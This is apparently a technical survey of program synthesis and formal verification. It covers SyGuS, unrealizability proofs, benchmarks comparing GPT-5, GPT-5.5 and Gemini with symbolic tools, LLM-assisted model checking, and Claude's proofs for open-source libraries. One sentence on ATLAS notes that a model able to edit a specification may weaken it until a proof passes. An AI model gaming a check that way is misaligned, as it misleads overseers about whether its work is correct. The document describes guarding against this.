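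A grammar narrows the search, but the problem often remains undecidable. As with distributed systems, trying candidates in order of size finds a solution if there is one but may never stop if there is none. Caulfield and colleagues proved that the problem is decidable for ordinary expression grammars when the data come from a fixed finite domain, because there are then only finitely many functions to consider, even if each can be written in infinitely many ways. The problem becomes undecidable for arrays and, more surprisingly, for bit vectors (strings of bits) if programs may join them into longer ones.

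Typical SyGuS problems use logical theories in which an SMT solver can always decide whether a given expression satisfies the specification, but no algorithm can always decide whether the grammar contains a correct one. The gap in difficulty between verification and synthesis is therefore wider than for finite-state systems, where synthesis is harder but still decidable. *Decidable Synthesis of Programs with Uninterpreted Functions* (2019) makes synthesis decidable for a class of programs with loops by treating operations as unknown functions, so that the program cannot rely on facts of arithmetic. The running time is doubly exponential in the number of program variables but linear in the size of the grammar.

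SyGuS can also complement reactive synthesis. In her lecture *Program Synthesis*, Piskac (2023) points out that reactive synthesis is good at control and SyGuS at data, while even trivial programs need both. Her example is a scheduler that must run the first of two tasks at least twice. Temporal Stream Logic leaves addition undefined, so its synthesis tool cannot infer that 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The combined method has a SyGuS solver find the calculation, adds the result to the specification as an assumption, and then runs reactive synthesis. Piskac and her colleagues used it to generate C code for a version of the Linux scheduler.

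### When the grammar excludes every correct program

Restricting the grammar to speed up the search can also remove every solution. In *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, Hu, Breck and colleagues (2019) take the grammar for the maximum of a and b and delete conditionals, leaving a, b, 0, 1 and addition. The reduced grammar still generates infinitely many expressions, but they all have the form ia + jb + k for fixed whole numbers i, j and k, and the maximum cannot be written in that form.

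Four inputs are enough to prove that no expression works. On (0,0) the answer must be 0, so k = 0. On (0,1) it must be 1, so j = 1. Similarly, (1,0) gives i = 1. The expression must therefore be a + b, which returns 2 on (1,1), where the maximum is 1. All four inputs are necessary, because a + b would pass without (1,1), 1 would pass without (0,0), a would pass without (0,1), and b would pass without (1,0).

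Hu and colleagues automated this kind of argument by turning it into a verification problem. They construct a program from the grammar and the examples. It makes arbitrary choices, builds a different expression for each sequence of choices, and evaluates that expression on all the examples at once. It then asserts that at least one result is wrong. If a standard verifier proves that the assertion always holds, no expression in the grammar is correct. The final proof for the maximum without conditionals took half a second.

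The tool Nope proved that 59 of 132 problems had no solution, taking about 16 seconds on average. No existing SyGuS solver could do this for any of them. Nope's developers had made the problems unsolvable on purpose, for instance by allowing one fewer conditional than the task required. Nope succeeded when the grammar was small and a few examples sufficed, and none of its successful proofs used more than nine. On one version of the problem of finding the maximum of four numbers, it ran out of time after collecting 17 examples.

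Examples cannot always prove that a grammar is too restrictive. Suppose the program must return a number larger than its input, and the grammar generates only the constants 1, 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. No constant is larger than every input, but for any finite list of inputs some constant is larger than all of them, so the loop would add examples forever. For grammars over linear integer arithmetic, *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2020) gives an exact test of whether any expression fits a finite list of examples, but the test doesn't help when no finite list is enough to prove the grammar too restrictive.

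### Symbolic tools and language models

Language models can write a program directly from a specification, without enumerating a grammar or searching for a proof. Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, compared symbolic tools with OpenAI's GPT-5 and with Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Besides synthesis from LTL, where both models did much worse than the symbolic tool, they tested three kinds of program synthesis:

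- SyGuS problems, with cvc5 as the symbolic tool.
- Distributed protocols in the specification language TLA⁺, with holes in one or two of the protocol's actions. The symbolic tool, PolySemist, enumerates ways to fill the holes and learns from counterexamples.
- Recursive functions on lists, trees and similar data, also with holes. The symbolic tool, Cataclyst, works in a similar way.

Each method had 10 minutes per problem, or 15 for recursive functions. The researchers ran Qwen repeatedly until an answer passed the verifier or time ran out, but asked GPT-5 only once. They showed neither model any counterexamples, to test what the models could do on their own.

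| Type of problem | Number of problems | Symbolic tool | Qwen | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyGuS | 148 | 137 (cvc5) | 96 | 143 |
| Distributed protocols | 171 | 140 (PolySemist) | 102 | 136 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 (Cataclyst) | 39 | 41 |

After a single attempt, GPT-5 roughly matched the symbolic tools, which had been built for these tasks. It was slower, averaging 29 seconds on the SyGuS problems it solved, compared with 1.8 seconds for cvc5. The 148 SyGuS attempts cost $2.62 in total. The methods also failed on different problems. Together they solved 147 of the SyGuS problems. The two models together solved 17 protocols that PolySemist did not, while PolySemist solved 16 that neither model did. Egolf and colleagues reasonably suggest running both kinds of tool in parallel.

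The word "solved" covers guarantees of different strength. For SyGuS, an SMT solver checked each answer against every input. A model checker verified the protocol answers only for fixed settings, such as a particular number of nodes. For recursive functions, where correctness is undecidable in general, the check was a search for counterexamples, so even Cataclyst can return a wrong program. An earlier study used a theorem prover to prove all of Cataclyst's solutions to these problems correct, but this verification came after synthesis.

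When Qwen solved a recursive function, it usually did so on the first or second attempt, while Cataclyst went through about 500 candidates on average. But on one function it failed to solve, Qwen gave 516 answers, of which only two were distinct. A systematic symbolic search can be designed never to try the same candidate twice. Showing Qwen its earlier answers might have reduced the repetition, but the experiment did not test this.

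Grammars make the search manageable for symbolic tools but seem to hinder language models. When Egolf and colleagues removed the grammar from the protocol problems and accepted any answer that passed the model checker, Qwen's total rose from 102 to 133 and GPT-5's from 136 to 149. Qwen gained partly because thousands of its earlier answers had broken the grammar's rules. GPT-5's answers had always followed them, so it probably gained because more programs now counted as correct, though with one attempt per problem some of the difference may be chance. GPT-5's 149 is higher than PolySemist's 140, but PolySemist still had to follow the grammar, so the two results are not for the same task.

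The SyGuS problems come from cvc5's own test suite, and the other two sets come from earlier papers on PolySemist and Cataclyst, so the problems presumably suit the symbolic tools. But all of them were public, so the models may have seen some in training. Both models are well behind the best ones available by late 2026, so the results probably understate what language models can now do. The SyGuS set contained only problems with a solution, so it did not test cases where the grammar contains no correct program. A tool like Nope can sometimes prove that none exists, which cannot be shown by rejecting a model's answers.

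## Language models that propose circuits for a model checker to test

GPT-5 roughly matched the symbolic tools on programs and protocols but did much worse on reactive systems. In the same experiments of March 2026, Egolf and colleagues gave it 433 specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL). It produced verified state machines for 229, while the synthesis tool ltlsynt solved 396. But two months later, *Natural Synthesis*, by Frederik Schmitt, Bernd Finkbeiner and five colleagues, reported that newer language models had solved more specifications than the winner of the 2025 reactive synthesis competition (SYNTCOMP).

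A circuit written by a language model is not correct by construction. It may well be correct, but only a separate proof can establish that, so both teams checked the models' answers with a model checker.

### Proposing, checking and repairing

Schmitt's team used reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. The model receives the specification in the competition's format and writes an implementation in Verilog, a language for describing hardware as registers and rules for updating them. Other programs translate the Verilog into logic gates and memory bits and check the resulting circuit against the specification. If the circuit fails, the model receives the counterexample and writes another version.

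Suppose the task is the two-client arbiter, and the model first proposes a circuit that grants the bus to client 1 whenever client 1 requests it, and to client 2 only when client 1 doesn't. The model checker can refute this with an execution in which both clients request the bus at every step and client 2 never gets it. The model might then add a register that records who had the last grant, so that clients who ask at the same time take turns. This circuit still fails if both clients ask at the first step and never again, because client 1 gets its grant but the circuit keeps no record of client 2's request. Given that counterexample, the model could add a register for each unanswered request, and the third version would satisfy all three of the arbiter's properties.

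Some of the competition's specifications are unrealizable, and the model has to identify them. For these it must write a circuit for the environment, with the inputs and outputs swapped. For the arbiter that has to grant every request at the very next step, a circuit that keeps both request signals on is enough, because no arbiter can then meet the specification. The model checker has to prove that the system fails however it responds. No environment circuit can defeat every system if the specification is realizable, so wrongly declaring a difficult specification unrealizable will fail this check.

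The team also split the proofs into smaller ones. A system circuit must satisfy every guarantee under the assumptions, and the model checker can prove the guarantees one at a time. An environment circuit must satisfy every assumption while violating at least one guarantee, and each assumption gets its own proof.

### Results on the competition's specifications

The team tried OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 1,586 LTL specifications of SYNTCOMP 2025. That year's winner, ltlsynt, had solved 1,297 of them.

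| Model | First attempt | After one counterexample | After two counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |

GPT-5.5 outperformed ltlsynt without feedback, while Gemini did so only after seeing a counterexample. For both models, the first round of feedback fixed about 30 percent of the remaining failures and the second about 15 percent. Some of this gain may come just from trying again. Egolf and colleagues ran the open model Qwen repeatedly without feedback, and on one specification it succeeded only on the 135th attempt.

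Reasoning made a far larger difference than feedback. The team ran GPT-5.5 at five settings, with one attempt per specification. The table gives the average length of its reasoning in tokens, the word fragments the model reads and writes.

| Reasoning setting | Average reasoning tokens | Specifications solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 123 |
| Low | 1,025 | 911 |
| Medium | 3,450 | 1,287 |
| High | 5,343 | 1,378 |
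| Highest | 6,892 | 1,392 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved fewer than one specification in twelve. With a thousand tokens of reasoning, it solved more than half, but raising the reasoning setting from high to highest let it solve only 14 more. At its highest setting, Gemini used more than twice as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and solved fewer specifications.

The models did especially well on large specifications. The competition's library includes kinds of system that come in different sizes, such as an arbiter for any number of clients. The team used the largest size of 57 of these. ltlsynt and the 2025 version of SemML each solved 19, while Gemini solved about 38 on average and GPT-5.5 solved 41.

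The detector that signals when all its clients have finished helps explain why. The Verilog version has a register with one bit per client. At each step, it turns on the bits of the clients that have just finished. If every bit is then on, it sends the signal and resets the register. With three clients, if client 1 finishes first, then client 3, then client 2, the signal comes at the third step. With 27 clients, the register can hold more than 134 million different values between steps, so a list of the machine's states would be enormous. But the Verilog module is only about twenty lines long, and adapting it to another number of clients means changing one number. A model that has solved the problem for three clients has therefore almost solved it for 27, while a symbolic tool may have to solve a much larger game.

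The comparison may not have been fair. The competition runs the symbolic tools on ordinary processors, with a time limit for each specification. The language models ran on their providers' hardware, whose size is not public, and in a single pass through the library GPT-5.5 used about 11 million reasoning tokens and Gemini about 24 million. One request on a difficult specification took three or four minutes. The specifications are also public, so the models may have seen some of them, or circuits for them, in training. The proof that a given circuit is correct still holds, but the totals are a less reliable guide to how the models would do on a new design.

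SemML 2.0 was not among the baselines either. In tests by Křetínský and colleagues on nearly the same library, it built 1,375 circuits within half an hour each, or 1,392 in its faster mode, which matches GPT-5.5's first attempt. GPT-5.5 with feedback still solved more, but its lead over SemML 2.0, the best symbolic tool, is less than half its 170-specification lead over ltlsynt. Both language models, however, are older than the best ones available in late 2026.

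### Why the earlier comparison came out the other way

| | Egolf and colleagues | *Natural Synthesis* |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Specifications | 433, all realizable | 1,586, realizable or not |
| Output | state machine or list of gates | Verilog |
| Reasoning | medium, at most 16,384 tokens of output | highest setting |
| Counterexamples shown | none | up to two |
| Solved by the model | 229 (53%) | 1,467 (92%) |
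| Solved by ltlsynt | 396 (91%) in 10 minutes each | 1,297 (82%) in the competition |

*Natural Synthesis* lists the earlier result as 229 out of 1,586, which makes it look much worse than it was, because GPT-5 attempted only 433 specifications and solved just over half of them. Schmitt's team attributes its better results to counterexamples, the use of Verilog, larger reasoning budgets and support for unrealizable specifications, though these factors were not equally important.

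Counterexamples explain little of the difference, since GPT-5.5 solved 88 percent on its first attempt. The output format mattered more. Egolf and colleagues ran GPT-5 twice, once asking for AIGER, the competition's format for circuits, and once for SMV, the input language of their model checker. AIGER describes a circuit as a list of numbered gates, in which even numbers stand for signals and odd numbers for their negations. One numbering mistake can invalidate the whole file. GPT-5 solved 150 specifications in AIGER and 229 in SMV, while Qwen solved 4 and 50. GPT-5's syntax errors fell from 145 in AIGER to 51 in SMV.

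Verilog probably helps further because it can declare and update a whole register in a line or two. The SMV prompt allowed only true-or-false variables, so a 27-bit register would have needed 27 variables, each with its own update rule.

GPT-5 also missed some answers because it reached the token limit in 72 of the 433 SMV attempts. But a higher limit can't fully explain GPT-5.5's better results. At its medium setting, GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent of the full library with an average of about 3,500 reasoning tokens, while GPT-5's output averaged about 8,900 tokens. The comparison is loose because the specifications and formats differed, but it suggests that the newer model was better at the task.

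The choice of specifications favoured ltlsynt. Egolf and colleagues used only specifications that the library marks as realizable, to avoid confusing the models. ltlsynt solved 91 percent of these, compared with 82 percent of the full library. GPT-5 solved five of the 37 specifications that ltlsynt did not, so running it alongside ltlsynt would have added very little.

The two studies are therefore compatible. The language model in the March study did badly, but it had little room to reason, an awkward output format, and specifications that suit symbolic tools. The May study got good results with a better model in better conditions. ltlsynt is still much faster when it succeeds. In the March experiments it took 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 107 seconds for GPT-5's correct SMV answers.

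### When the model checker runs out of time

Egolf and colleagues also model-checked ltlsynt's solutions, although in principle this was unnecessary. The model checker confirmed 354 of the 396 and reached its ten-minute limit on the other 42. Of GPT-5's 361 SMV answers, it proved 229 correct, while 51 had syntax errors and 40 violated the specification. It timed out on the remaining 41, and did so again when the researchers reran each one with the same limit.

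A designer has much better grounds for trusting ltlsynt's 42 solutions than GPT-5's 41 answers. ltlsynt derived each solution from a winning strategy, so they are correct unless the tool has a bug, and the 354 successful checks are good evidence that it works as intended. GPT-5's 41 answers have no comparable support, but among the GPT-5 answers that the model checker could decide, 85 percent were correct, and at that rate about 35 of the 41 would be too. The true share may be lower, because circuits that are hard to check may also be hard to get right. Nobody knows which of the 41 are correct, so an engineer who needs a guarantee can't use any of them. Egolf and colleagues therefore counted the 42 as solved and the 41 as failures.

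Schmitt's team ran into the same limit. Many of their specifications remained unsolved because the model checker timed out, so their totals are a lower bound on how many correct circuits the models wrote. The team calls scalable hardware verification a necessary next step.

Using a language model to propose circuits partly reverses the comparison between synthesis and verification, because writing the circuit can become easy while proving it correct becomes hard. Guessing a circuit and then checking it works well when a small correct circuit exists and its proof is manageable, since model checking is in theory far easier than synthesis, whose worst case is doubly exponential. But a short description can define a great deal of state. The word-list specification, for example, needs one bit of memory for every possible n-bit word. The Verilog is equally short for n = 5 and n = 20, but a bit-level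 model checker has to reason about 32 bits in the first case and more than a million in the second.

The designer also can't tell from a language model's failures, such as three failed attempts by GPT-5.5, whether the specification is realizable. The classical algorithm would eventually determine this.

An LTL formula describes infinite executions, so a state machine that reaches a dead end and stops has no execution that could violate the formula, and it would pass a naive check against any specification. Egolf and colleagues therefore had the model checker confirm that every state has a successor. They also tested whether GPT-5's 229 correct machines were deterministic by running two copies of each on the same inputs and proving that the copies never differ. The proof succeeded for 225, and they inspected the other four by hand. ltlsynt's solutions needed neither test because their format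 can only describe deterministic circuits that never stop.

### Language models that help with the proof

Checking has become a bottleneck, so language models may be useful there too. In *CIll*, Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) used one to help a model checker verify hardware that people had already designed.

Their method relies on inductive properties. A property is inductive if it holds at the start and if no step can lead from a state that satisfies it to one that doesn't. Proving this requires looking at only one step at a time, however many states the circuit has. Unfortunately, a property can be true without being inductive. In one of their examples, a circuit receives the numbers a, b and c and stores

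r1 = a + b, r2 = c, r3 = a + c, r4 = b.

At the next step it stores d1 = r1 + r2 and d2 = r3 + r4, and the designer wants to prove that d1 and d2 are always equal. They are, since both equal a + b + c. But a single-step check also covers states in which d1 equals d2 while r1 + r2 differs from r3 + r4, and from such a state the next step makes d1 and d2 unequal. The circuit can never reach these states, but the model checker first has to prove that.

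The helper property r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 rules them out. It is inductive, and so is the original property when combined with it. A person can find the helper property by reading the code. IC3, a widely used model-checking algorithm, instead looks for combinations of conditions on individual bits, and the number of conditions it needs for this equation grows exponentially with the bit width of the numbers.

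Su and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.2 read the design and write such helper properties. If a helper is false or does not rule out the problematic states, ChatGPT receives a counterexample and tries again. The model checker has to prove every helper as well as the original property, so a mistake by ChatGPT wastes time but can't produce a false proof. Any run in which ChatGPT changes the design or adds assumptions counts as a failure.

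The tests consisted of 222 checks of whether three small processors, NERV, PicoRV32 and SERV, execute their instructions correctly. Conventional model-checking engines settled 146 within five hours each and left 76 open. With the helpers, the model checker proved all five open checks for NERV and all 38 for PicoRV32, although one of those ran past the time limit. Most of the proofs took one to four hours, most of it spent on the language model's reasoning.

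The method proved none of the 33 open checks for SERV, a processor that handles numbers one bit at a time. A single addition therefore takes dozens of steps, and the shortest execution that exposes a wrong helper can be close to 100 steps long. The method also failed on PicoRV32's eight multiplication and division instructions in their original form. The successful proofs for these instructions used a standard substitute that replaces the arithmetic with simpler operations on bits.

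These processors existed before anyone tried to verify them, but a language model that writes its own circuit could write the helper properties at the same time and choose a design for which they are simple. *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) builds checking into the construction of recursive programs in a different way. A symbolic search uses a small language model's word-by-word predictions to decide what to try first, and discards a partial program as soon as no completion can be correct. The search solved 30 of 32 problems, compared with none for the model alone and 22 for the best search without a model.

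### One design for every size

The problem is harder when a design has a parameter, such as the detector for n clients. The goal is a single Verilog module that works for every n, but no algorithm can decide in general whether such a module exists or whether a given one is correct. Schmitt's team still asked language models for one for each of the 57 kinds of system. They found no existing tool mature enough to use as a baseline.

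The team checked each module at various sizes, up to the largest in the competition's library. A violation at any size is an error, so the model can still learn from the counterexample. On average, GPT-5.5 produced passing modules for 35.7 of the 57 systems, and feedback did not improve this figure. Feedback raised Gemini's average from 35 to 38.3. Both results are close to the models' results when they only had to write a circuit for the largest size, so writing a general design was only slightly harder than writing a large specific one.

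Passing the checks is much weaker evidence of correctness here than it is for a circuit of fixed size. Suppose the detector counted finished clients with a five-bit counter and sent its signal when the count reached n, instead of testing whether every bit in its register is on. It would work for up to 31 clients, but with 32 it would never send the signal, because a five-bit counter can't hold 32. The library's largest detector has 27 clients, so the faulty module would pass every check.

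*Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) applies the propose-and-check loop to software designs, with a similar limitation, because its model checker examines executions only up to a set length. However, the loop can keep its full guarantee outside hardware. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), a language model proposes strategies for games with several players, and a formal check certifies them.

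Checking a module at particular sizes cannot establish that it works for every n, which requires a general proof. No automatic procedure can always find such a proof, but a person or a language model sometimes can. For the detector with one bit per client, the main part of the proof is easy. For any number of clients, a client's bit is on after each step if and only if that client has finished since the last signal.

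## Writing code and proof together, compared with proving finished code

A programmer who has to prove that a program works for every input and every size can write the proof after finishing the code, or write the two together. Writing them together has the advantage that the programmer can still change the code when the proof gets stuck.

### Deriving a program step by step

In the late 1960s the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that programmers should develop a program and its correctness proof together. Stepwise refinement turned this idea into a method in which the programmer starts from the specification and replaces it piece by piece with more concrete program text, proving each replacement correct before making the next.

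A program for the integer square root, specified by z² ≤ n < (z + 1)², can be derived by splitting the specification in two. The first half, z² ≤ n, becomes a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass through a loop, and the loop runs until the second half also holds. Setting z to 0 makes the invariant true at the start. While (z + 1)² ≤ n, the program adds 1 to z, and the loop condition guarantees that z² ≤ n remains true. The loop must stop because z keeps growing but z² cannot exceed n, and when it stops, both halves hold. Almost every line follows from the proof, but the programmer still has to choose the invariant. Choosing z² ≤ n < y² instead, and halving the gap between z and y until y = z + 1, leads to a much faster program.

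Tools for Jean-Raymond Abrial's B method support this way of working by generating the conditions to prove at each refinement. Matra Transport used the method for the safety-critical software of Line 14 of the Paris Métro, a driverless line that opened in 1998.

Tobias Runge and colleagues compared correctness by construction with post hoc verification in a user study published in 2019. Participants wrote and verified small programs both ways, using a separate tool for each method. They thought the refinement tool gave good feedback and helped them more in finding defects. But they tended to work by trial and error, altering both code and specification, and some of the programs they constructed by refinement still had defects. The study was qualitative and the programs were exercises, so it is better evidence of how newcomers experience the two methods than of the effort each requires on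 a large system.

Both approaches took a lot of work on large systems. The standard reference point is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts its verification at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The kernel's developers had designed it with the proof in mind, so verifying it was easier than verifying code that someone else had finished years earlier.

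In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects language models to change these economics. He argues that proofs suit these models unusually well because a small, trusted checker rejects every invalid proof.

### Using unfinished proofs as feedback

In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, published in May 2026, Shubham Agarwal and colleagues had language-model agents work in the order Dijkstra recommended. A person writes the specification in the proof assistant Rocq. The agents then extend the implementation and its proof together in small steps, and Rocq checks the unfinished result after each one.

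The paper illustrates this with a counter. The specification names a starting state, init, an operation inc that increments the counter, and an operation read that returns the count. It has two requirements:

- read(init) = 0
- read(inc(s)) = read(s) + 1, for every state s

The specification leaves open how to store the count. Suppose an agent stores it as the length of a list. It defines init as the empty list and read as the list's length, which is enough to prove the first requirement. It leaves the body of inc and the proof of the second requirement as holes, using the Rocq keyword Admitted, and Rocq accepts the file. Next, the agent defines inc as adding one element and proves that the length grows by one. No holes remain, so the counter is finished and proved. Storing the count as a plain number would satisfy the same specification more efficiently.

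Rocq can accept an unfinished file that no one can finish. For example, an agent could define read to return 0 in every state, prove the first requirement and leave the second as a hole. Rocq would accept this file too, but no definition of inc would make the second requirement provable, because 0 would have to equal 1. The system therefore also tracks how many proofs are still open and goes back to an earlier version if the work stalls.

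A second kind of agent acts when going back is not enough. If the design looks promising but one proof is stuck, the agent suggests helper lemmas, which are smaller statements that would imply the one being proved. If the design itself seems to be the problem, the agent starts over with a new design. A coordinating program runs several attempts in parallel, measures each implementation's speed even before its proof is complete, and checks finished proofs for vacuous solutions.

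The agents may change the code and the proof but not the specification. *ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar precaution when generating verified programs in the language Dafny. It fixes the specification before the model writes any code, because a model that can edit the specification may weaken it until the proof succeeds.

Once the agents fill the last hole, Rocq checks a complete proof of a complete program, as it would in post hoc verification. The guarantee is therefore the same, and the two approaches differ only in how the agents arrive at the program.

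### Seven key-value stores

Agarwal's team tested the system on distributed key-value stores. These keep a value under each key and hold copies of the data, called replicas, on several machines. Messages between replicas can arrive late or in the wrong order, so a client may see different data depending on which replica answers. The specifications limit how confusing this can get:

- Read-your-writes: a client that has written a value later reads that value or a newer one.
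- Monotonic writes: every replica applies a client's writes in the order in which the client made them.
- Monotonic reads: a client that has seen a value never sees an older one afterwards.
- Causal consistency: a client that sees an update can also see everything the update depended on. If someone uploads a photo and then comments on it, nobody sees the comment without the photo.

A fifth specification combines the first two. Causal consistency has three versions. One comes from Chapar, an earlier project that experts had verified by hand. The team wrote the other two, one of which lets each client subscribe to particular topics. This brings the total to seven specifications.

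The team compared its system with two ordinary coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, under the same prompt and budget. It also tested a version of its own system that had to finalize the implementation before proving it. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three, and the typical time and cost of the full system.

| Specification | Codex | Claude Code | Full system | Code first, proof afterwards | Time | Cost |
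|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-your-writes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 h | $52 |
| Monotonic writes | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 h | $58 |
| Both of these | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 h | $93 |
| Monotonic reads | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 h | $102 |
| Causal consistency (Chapar) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 h | $148 |
| Causal consistency (the team's) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 h | $155 |
| Causal consistency with topics | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 h | $136 |

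The full system solved all seven specifications and each coding agent solved two, counting a specification as solved if at least two runs succeeded. The full system took an average of about 6.8 hours and $106 per specification. The team calls this a roughly 200-fold speedup over the 9 to 12 months that experts had needed for a proof of this kind. But the system started from specifications that the experts had already written, so the comparison leaves out the work of writing them.

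Freezing the implementation before writing the proof reduced the number of successful runs from 20 of 21 to 4 of 21, and four of the seven specifications had no successful runs. The same change had a much smaller effect on VERINA, a set of 189 small programming tasks in the proof assistant Lean, where the number solved fell from 176 to 160. Unlike a distributed store, a short function usually involves few design decisions that could make its proof much harder.

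### How a design can split a proof

The hardest part of proving causal consistency is showing that a replica applies an update only after applying everything the update depends on. The system's first attempt at Chapar's specification kept each replica's data as one large object, as the specification does. The proof then had to deal with all undelivered messages at all replicas at once, and the agent found no way to divide it.

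The system abandoned this design and gave each key its own entry, which records who wrote the value, how many updates that writer had made, and which earlier updates the write depended on. The proof now split into lemmas about one message, one entry or one replica's clock, which the agent could prove separately. The finished proof has 79 lemmas, and the proof and code together are about 3,000 lines long.

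Something similar happened with monotonic reads. The first design stored the data as a function from keys to values, and the proof stalled. The second used a list with one entry for each combination of key and client. A write changes only one entry, so the proof has to consider just four cases, depending on whether another entry has the same key and whether it has the same client.

When the system had to settle its implementation before writing the proof, it kept the data layout closest to Chapar's specification. It could then add lemmas but not reorganise the data. Codex and Claude Code could reorganise the data but also kept the specification's layout, and they got stuck on the same cases.

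The totals alone do not show that the freedom to redesign was decisive, because removing other parts of the system did comparable damage. Without the agent's suggestions for helper lemmas, 5 of the 21 runs succeeded, and without its option to restart from a new design, 8 did. Only 1 succeeded when Rocq accepted or rejected each step without giving detailed error messages. Every component is evidently necessary for the harder specifications. The histories of individual runs are better evidence for the mechanism, since they record where each proof got stuck and which design change allowed it to continue. For small functions, good feedback seems to matter more than redesign. Removing the error messages cut the VERINA total to 110, a much larger drop than finalizing the code first caused.

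Post hoc verification can also fail because the code is wrong. In another experiment, Codex received four of the formal specifications, wrote 100 implementations of each without proofs, and chose the best one for each. Its choices for monotonic reads and causal consistency violated their specifications in a single test scenario, so they could not be proved correct. Its choice for monotonic writes passed the test, but the team's system could not prove it within the budget, so that code may be wrong or may be correct but hard to prove. Only the choice for read-your-writes was proved correct.

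Designs that are easy to prove need not be slow. The new store for Chapar's specification handled up to three times as many operations per second as one of Chapar's own implementations. For monotonic reads, the agents' version was up to 1.4 times as fast as the experts' reference implementation. The reference adds a layer to its data with every write, and each read has to work through the layers, while the agents' list grows only with the number of keys and clients. But these references are research code, and the specifications omit much of what a production database needs, such as the ability to add machines while it is running and to recover from faults.

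Making a program easier to prove sometimes makes it slower. Wang and Sun (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, give the example of a function that finds the first position of a value x in an array. A compact version moves a pointer through the array and returns as soon as it finds x. The verifier Frama-C times out on this version because it has to work out from the pointer arithmetic that no earlier element equals x. The provable version uses a numbered index and a result variable that starts at −1 and changes only at the first match. An invariant can then state directly that the part of the array already searched contains no x before the recorded position. But this loop continues to the end of the array even if the first element matches. This slowdown is avoidable, since verifiers can also handle an indexed loop that returns early if it has the right invariant.

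Wang and Sun's system writes C code and its formal annotations together. On a set of competition-style programming problems, 58.7 percent of its solutions had a proof and matched the stated requirement, compared with 6.5 percent for the baseline. The system could repair its failures, while the baseline had only one attempt at each problem, so an unknown part of the gain came from the extra attempts.

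### Proofs for libraries that already exist

Five months after Agarwal's paper, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a much larger project, a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which people had written without proof in mind.

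All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a small program that passes generated inputs to a library and checks for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned these existing tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem for each test is that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Over a few weeks, Claude wrote proofs for 239 tests, and Rocq checked them. Running the tests could not establish the same result, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size.

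The theorems apply only to single-threaded RISC-V binaries (RISC-V is an open processor design) that include all the library code they need and run with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux. The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the tests never reach, and a library function that returns a wrong answer without crashing may still satisfy the theorem.

Claude could not prove every program as it stood. If some input makes a program crash, the theorem is false, and somebody has to repair the code before a proof can exist. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, including one for a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. If a library needed such a fix,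 the proof applies to the repaired version, so it protects users only once they install that version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of programs that Claude could not prove. The 123 libraries are therefore the project's successes, and they can't be used to estimate how often Claude would fail to prove an arbitrary library.

The proofs are also very long, totaling about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET gives the example of a binary with 18,000 instructions whose proof is roughly 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. No human team would write that much to prove that a program doesn't crash. If a model writes the proof and a small program checks it, a longer proof takes more computing time, but nobody has to read it.

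Proofs of finished code can establish more than the absence of crashes. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. Claude had to work with design decisions that the code's developers had made long before.

### When retrofitting is enough

The two projects differ in their models, their budgets and the properties they proved, so their success rates are not comparable. Agarwal's test with the implementation fixed first is closer to a controlled comparison, but it covers only one kind of system. Together, they suggest that the property being proved matters more than the amount of code. A proof that a program never crashes can largely be done one function at a time, by checking that each memory access uses a valid address. The proof is long, but it splits into many small pieces whatever the design.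 Causal consistency depends on how all the replicas and messages interact, and whether its proof splits into small pieces depends on how the designer arranged the data.

A similar case in hardware is SERV, the processor on which Su and colleagues' method proved none of the open checks. SERV handles one bit at a time, which saves circuitry, and anyone verifying the finished design has to work with that choice.

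For most existing software, there is no such choice, because other programs depend on exactly how a library behaves, including its oddities, and a replacement may change that behavior. Anthropic's project provides a rough measure of this risk. Besides verifying old code, Claude wrote a new interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. OpenNET reports that the interpreter agreed with CPython, the standard implementation, on 99.95 percent of 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The differences were known edge cases, but several hundred programs still behaved differently. Verifying finished code avoids this risk because it changes the code only to make repairs.

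Rewriting can still be worthwhile for a small component that a lot depends on. Amazon Web Services rewrote the engine that decides which requests its customers' policies allow and verified the new version in Dafny. According to Bakšys and colleagues, other software calls this engine a billion times per second.

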